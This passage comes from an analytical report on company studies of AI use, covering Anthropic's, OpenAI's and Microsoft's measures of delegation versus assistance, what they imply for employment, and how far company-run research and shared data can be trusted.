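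For work-related messages, however, they estimate in a passage quoted by National Review that about 56% were Doing, and that nearly three quarters of those were writing tasks. Since about 27% of all messages concerned work, only about a third of personal messages can have been Doing, so Asking's overall lead comes from personal use. A later study, *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), applied OpenAI's labels to ChatGPT conversations in those countries and also found that work leaned towards Doing.

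Chatterji and colleagues have other reasons for stressing decision support. Asking was growing faster than Doing, and both users and a classifier rated responses to Asking messages more highly. But satisfaction and frequency are poor measures of economic value. One good answer about a supplier could save a firm more than editing a hundred emails would, or it could save nothing because the firm would have chosen the same supplier anyway.

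In OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, an OpenAI tool that can open files, run commands and carry out work in several steps. They describe people as using Codex more to produce work than to consult it, and contrast this with ChatGPT, where Asking is common. However, they sorted Codex requests by type of task and did not report the shares of Asking and Doing. One common type, understanding existing code, probably includes many questions that the older classifier would have labelled Asking.

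OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one Codex request that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share who had made a request that would take a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

These percentages describe people who already used Codex. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used it in the previous 28 days, so fewer than 1% had made half-hour requests with it. A model estimated the times from the requests of a 0.1% sample of accounts, whose holders had all agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI calls the estimates directional.

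The measure also rises when people use Codex more, because one long request in a month is enough for a user to count. If 2% of requests are worth more than eight hours, someone who makes five requests has about a 10% chance of making at least one that long, and someone who makes 20 has about a 33% chance. Requests probably did get longer, but a twelvefold rise in this share does not mean the typical request grew twelvefold.

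The figures also do not show that Codex finished the work. Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to works agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026) notes that the study does not directly prove gains in productivity or software quality, and that more output does not necessarily mean more completed work.

### What Microsoft's two labels add

The user's goal and the AI's actions usually differ. In 96% of the Copilot conversations that Tomlinson and colleagues studied, fewer activities belonged to both the user's goal and Copilot's actions than to only one of them. Typically, the user was trying to get something done while Copilot explained, taught or advised.

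The 40% of conversations with no overlap between the two lists may include some in which people delegated work to AI. For example, someone who wants to sell a house might ask Copilot to write the advertisement. The user goal is selling and the AI action is writing, so the lists might not overlap, even though the user delegated all of the writing.

Tomlinson and colleagues use the distinction to compare occupations. A high score for AI actions suggests that workers could delegate some tasks, and a high score for user goals suggests that they could do the same tasks with AI's help. They expect relatively more delegation in media and financial operations, and more assistance in jobs such as food preparation. The two scores are strongly correlated, so an occupation's overall score matters much more than the difference between its two scores.

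### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict between Claude and ChatGPT in 2025 comes from differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI define their categories. Anthropic counts working through a draft with an AI as augmentation, while OpenAI mostly counts it as Doing. Augmentation on Claude (52% in November 2025) and Asking on ChatGPT (49%) have similar shares but refer to different behaviour.

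The share of use that counts as delegation also depends on whether one counts conversations or messages. Suppose one person gets a blog post from a single prompt and another takes 13 prompts. Delegation then makes up half of the conversations but only one of the 14 messages. OpenAI's labels might put all 14 messages under Doing.

In the Codex study, Codex's share of use depends heavily on how use is measured. Fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of individual users' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. Among engineers with employer accounts, Codex produced 26.8% of the average person's output tokens but 88.3% of the group's total, because those who used it did so heavily.

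Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code with chat is the best evidence that the product changes people's behaviour, because it uses the same rating and the same types of output for both. OpenAI's data are consistent with this. In one week in June 2026, Codex used an external tool, such as a file or a web search, in 60.3% of its turns, compared with 21.9% for ChatGPT. The two products still overlap, so it would be too simple to say that ChatGPT users ask and Codex users delegate.

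Delegation also varies among users. Codex accounted for 16.5% of output tokens among individuals, 63.3% among employer accounts and 99.8% among OpenAI's own workers. Johnston and colleagues argue that access to a capable model cannot explain such gaps by itself, and that training, access to company files and management expectations matter. OpenAI's workers also have no usage limits. Appel and colleagues found more automation in countries where few people use Claude, even after adjusting for the kinds of task.

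In February 2026, people who had joined at least six months earlier iterated more and delegated less than newer users, although Anthropic had suggested that skilled users would delegate more. This may be because experienced users get better results by staying involved, or because they had moved the work they wanted to delegate from the app to Claude Code.

A shift of that kind would lower the automated share in the app even if nobody delegated less. Suppose 45 of every 100 conversations are automated and 20 of those move to Claude Code. The app's automated share then falls from 45% to 31% (25 of the remaining 80). The app's figures from late 2025 onwards are therefore weak evidence about whether Claude users as a whole were delegating less.

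The effect of the data's date is the hardest to isolate. Microsoft's conversations come from 2024, before capable agents were widely available, and OpenAI compares ChatGPT in 2025 with Codex in 2026. Different definitions probably explain most of the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and the spread of agents explains much of the delegation that both companies reported in 2026.

### From delegated tasks to jobs

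None of the labels shows whether an occupation will shrink. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against assuming that AI destroys jobs when it performs tasks and raises pay when it assists workers. Their example is the cash machine, which automated a core part of a bank teller's work. But the number of teller jobs rose, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers spent less time on deposits and withdrawals and more on relationships with customers.

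As an invented example, suppose a bank has 100 branches with 20 tellers each. Cash machines cut the number each branch needs to 13, and the savings lead the bank to open 60 more branches. It now employs 2,080 tellers instead of 2,000. If it had opened only 20 new branches, it would employ 1,560.

Augmentation can reduce employment by the same logic. If AI helps each translator handle twice as many contracts but clients want only 50% more translation, employers need a quarter fewer translators. In both cases, the effect on employment depends on how much demand grows and how employers reorganise, which chat logs don't record.

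The labels may still be somewhat informative about groups of jobs. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 study of job advertisements by Chen and colleagues, who found lower demand in occupations prone to automation and higher demand in those where people work with AI. This pattern across occupations does not mean that the label on a conversation predicts the user's own job prospects.

Classifying AI use as delegation or collaboration does not capture some changes that people at companies describe. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) drew on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described reduced hiring but few layoffs, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the effect. They also said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles.

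Delegating work to AI also creates the work of supervising it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Over the same period, junior positions became a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Anthropic is an extreme case because it develops AI, but its experience shows that a label such as "directive" leaves out the work of supervising agents.

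### What heavy delegators expect

In April 2026, Anthropic began a survey that it could link to respondents' use of Claude. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. Each person's automation share was the proportion of their sessions that were either directive or feedback loops.

People with higher automation shares were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security, chance of finding a new job, and sense of meaning, autonomy and human contact at work over the next year. The link was strongest for pay and finding a job. The people who delegated most also expected AI to be able to do more of their tasks. They were more likely to think that AI was making their skills more valuable, and about as likely as others to say they were learning more. Anthropic notes that people can feel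 they are learning while their skills erode.

A few sessions give only a rough idea of someone's habits. For a person who delegates half the time, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five sessions and 11 with 20. This random error usually weakens a correlation, so it is unlikely to have created the link.

Selection is a bigger problem, because enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect more from AI. The results barely changed when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but that is a crude measure of enthusiasm. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% of the linked sample were women. One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The survey did not reach people who had never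 used Claude, and anyone who had lost a job to AI and stopped using Claude would be missing from the linked sample.

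## Can companies be trusted to study their own products?

Anthropic's survey, like most of the research described so far, came from a company that earns money when people use AI. Critics of this research worry about which results the companies publish, how they present them, whom they choose to study, and how little outsiders can check. They rarely accuse the companies of inventing figures.

### Choosing what to publish

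Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the paper came out. WIRED reported his departure in December, and eWeek summarised the report in *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). According to WIRED's sources, Cunningham wrote in an internal farewell message that the economics team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. Other people told WIRED anonymously that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses and preferred positive findings, like a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

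OpenAI denied suppressing research. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. He added that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes".

These replies don't settle the matter, because a team can publish more papers and still hold back the awkward ones. Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should fix the problems it finds, or that it should consider a paper's effects before releasing it. But the allegations rest largely on anonymous sources, and eWeek doesn't name any study that OpenAI blocked.

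Choosing which results to publish can mislead readers even when every published figure is right. Suppose a company studies ten occupations and finds that AI raised hiring by 5% in five of them and cut it by 5% in the other five. If it publishes only the first five results, readers see an average gain of 5% when the true average is zero, and checking the published papers would not reveal the problem. The Cunningham case therefore gives little reason to doubt the figures in the ChatGPT paper, but it is a reason to allow for the possibility of bad news on subjects OpenAI has published little about.

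### Framing, and warnings that may also advertise

The numbers in the following three publications may be accurate, but the interpretation favours the seller. Counts and colleagues at Microsoft treat kinds of work that people rarely do with M365 Copilot as room for growth, though low use could equally mean that Copilot is bad at that work or that people prefer to do it themselves. Johnston and colleagues at OpenAI use data on Codex, an agent that OpenAI sells, to describe a broad shift towards agents. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), a release of Signals data filed under "Global Affairs", opens with the claim that adoption is "widening and deepening".

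The companies also publish less flattering findings. Anthropic asked Claude users about their work and compared their answers with its measure of each occupation's exposure, meaning how much people already use Claude for that occupation's tasks. For every 10-point rise in exposure, the share of people who saw AI as a threat to their job rose by 1.3 points. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Earlier in 2026, TechInformed reported, Anthropic's economists had found no clear effect on unemployment but tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers.

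Anthropic's economists have been less alarming than their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasts that warning with an edition of the Economic Index in which AI mostly helped people do their jobs. Fortune (2026) found a similar tension between Amodei and Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who expects AI to expand what workers can accomplish. Fortune also noted that markets need time to create new work, which weakens the optimistic view if AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind, as Amodei says. The disagreement suggests that the economists do not simply repeat the company's position.

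A warning can still benefit the company that issues it. A company that says AI will replace junior office workers is also saying that AI can do their work, which may attract employers and investors. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would suit it. Neither motive would make the warnings false, but a company isn't necessarily being candid when it publishes a gloomy finding.

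A better test of a company's candour is whether it publishes findings that would put off customers. By that standard, Microsoft's finding that Copilot was poor at visual design in 2024 is stronger evidence that a company is being candid than Anthropic's report that its agents work six hours for every hour an employee works.

### What outsiders can check

All three companies release data. Microsoft publishes its AI applicability scores on GitHub, and Anthropic releases datasets with its Economic Index. OpenAI offers its Signals data for download with a data dictionary that explains the method. The licence for *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lets anyone reuse the figures if they give credit.

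Outsiders can use these files to redo the later steps of an analysis, such as combining Microsoft's scores with government employment figures. But they cannot redo the first step, in which a model labels each conversation by subject, because none of the companies releases the conversations. This is a serious gap, since the models' labels often differed from people's when researchers compared them.

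The companies have good reasons to withhold conversations, and even totals can expose individuals. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will protect privacy better but hide more rare uses.

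In 2026, as a compromise, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and Anthropic passed on only the grouped results. The contracts let Anthropic review the work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that could help people misuse Claude, but otherwise left the teams free to publish findings Anthropic might dislike. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

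The pilot partly addresses the complaint that companies choose the questions, but it does less to reduce labelling errors. The teams could test their questions only on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations. Its staff removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected the wording had misled Claude.

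Anthropic also warns in its appendix that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if it is asked for one. If 5% of conversations contained a real problem and the question had no option for "none", Claude would still assign a problem to the other 95%.

The teams' independence was also limited. Anthropic chose teams it already knew, paid for the analysis and made the final decision about what data to share. In each study, it altered or removed groups of conversations covering 3–4% of those it reviewed, mainly to hide how users had evaded its safeguards. The pilot also left out business plans and API traffic, so it covered little of the use that employers pay for. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. This is reassuring about privacy, but they did not check whether Claude had labelled the conversations correctly.

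Academic safeguards do not settle whether a company's research on its own products can be trusted. An outside co-author, such as the Harvard economist David Deming on the ChatGPT paper, can object to a misleading claim or refuse to sign the paper, but cannot report on studies that the company never starts. Ethics reviewers protect the people whose messages researchers analyse, and do not vouch for the conclusions. A competing-interest statement discloses that an author works for the company, but readers still have to judge whether that affected the results.

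Companies also fund scholars directly. Anthropic pays for outside research through its Economic Futures Program, and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute has outside fellows. This money can bring in people with different questions, although scholars who hope for another grant have a reason to avoid offending the funder. Scholars probably depend more on the companies' data than on their money. An economist who loses an Anthropic grant can apply elsewhere, but only Anthropic can provide access to Claude conversations.

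### Customers and staff as subjects

In November 2026, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic published findings from 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) recounts in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving posts unfilled after people resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after it began using an AI agent for the checks.

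Neely calls the study "a signal rather than a census", which seems right. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that Anthropic chose the companies for their range, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for American employers in general. The sample did not include firms that had tried Claude and given it up. Managers may also credit AI for hiring cuts they would have made anyway.

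Faisal adds that contractors, especially those overseas, felt the effects first. The interviews are more useful for learning how companies cut hiring than for estimating how many do.

A month earlier, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues had studied Anthropic's own workforce. The junior share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026 among new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% among all technical staff. The number of junior staff may still have grown, because the company had tripled in size over the previous year, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻. If the technical staff had grown from 100 to 300, for example, the number of junior staff at those shares would have doubled from 21 to 42.

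Some evidence does link the change to AI. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Adopters added far more code afterwards, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But the researchers acknowledge that the engineers did not adopt agents at random times. If engineers tended to adopt them at the start of large projects, their output would have risen anyway.

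Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study, weeks before the company was expected to list on the stock market. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company about to sell shares benefits from a study in which its product raises output. But only an employer can combine hiring records, usage logs and staff interviews in this way, so ignoring such studies would mean losing that evidence.

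OpenAI's data on its own workers are a poorer guide to AI use at other firms, because OpenAI makes Codex and lets them use it without limit.

### How a list of occupations became a list of doomed jobs

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson and colleagues listed the 40 occupations with the highest AI applicability scores. News reports presented them as jobs that AI was about to eliminate. The researchers replied in Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement* (August 2025) that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated". They repeated their caution about gaps in O*NET and added that it is nearly impossible to tell which conversations took place at work. They also thought their method was unlikely to produce firm conclusions about job losses.

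They were right about what the scores mean, and the original paper had included the same warning. But a ranked list of occupations is easy to misread this way, even for specialists. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, summarise the Microsoft results as indicating that writing, programming and sales jobs are "now highly susceptible to automation". Tomlinson and colleagues had measured where a chatbot might be useful, which includes helping people who keep their jobs.

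### Official use and employment data

The scores now feed into official statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) alongside the government's employment projections for 2025–35. TechInformed reports that the bureau combined five outside sources, two of them based on observed use of Claude and Copilot, and placed 206 occupations in its highest category. The bureau does not say that these jobs will disappear.

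Combining several sources limits the influence of any one company, but the sources are not fully independent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lists the predictions by Eloundou and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, so staff at AI companies contributed to three of the five sources. Anthropic's measure uses theoretical task ratings from 2023, so it partly repeats the theoretical evidence in the other sources.

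Broady and colleagues compared Microsoft's scores with government data on jobs, matching 38 of the 40 highest-scoring occupations and 35 of the 40 lowest-scoring ones. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 335,800 in the high-scoring group and fell slightly in the low-scoring group. The researchers suggest that AI may have helped workers in the high-scoring jobs more than it replaced them.

However, most of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The paper's annual figures give a different picture if the comparison starts in 2022:

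| Change in employment | Highest AI applicability | Lowest AI applicability |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | +4.1% | −1.3% |
| 2022 to 2024 | about +2% | about +6% |

Employment in the high-scoring group fell slightly in 2024. This doesn't prove that AI eliminated jobs, because many low-scoring occupations involve physical work and were still recovering from the pandemic. But the growth since 2019 is weak evidence that AI is harmless to employment, since most of that growth happened before many people used generative AI.

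Later figures look worse for exposed jobs. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The group lost about 20,000 jobs, but would have gained about 80,000 if it had grown at the overall rate. Some of the shortfall may have other causes. Secretarial work, for example, was shrinking long before ChatGPT.

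### Independent checks on usage figures

Researchers can check claims about employment against government data, but those data show little about what people do with chatbots. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage data: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real AI conversations.

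The few outside comparisons give mixed results. The Bank of Korea's survey implies that Microsoft counts too few users, while the Open Source Economic Index shows AI being used for far fewer tasks than Anthropic found. Neither measures exactly the same thing as the company figure it is compared with.

METR came closer to a direct test during Anthropic's pilot. It compared Claude's time estimates for programming tasks from an earlier study with the known times developers had taken. The two were correlated, which supports using Claude to tell longer tasks from shorter ones, but Claude could still consistently overestimate. If two tasks took 30 and 60 minutes and Claude estimated 60 and 120, it would rank them correctly but double the apparent time people need without AI.
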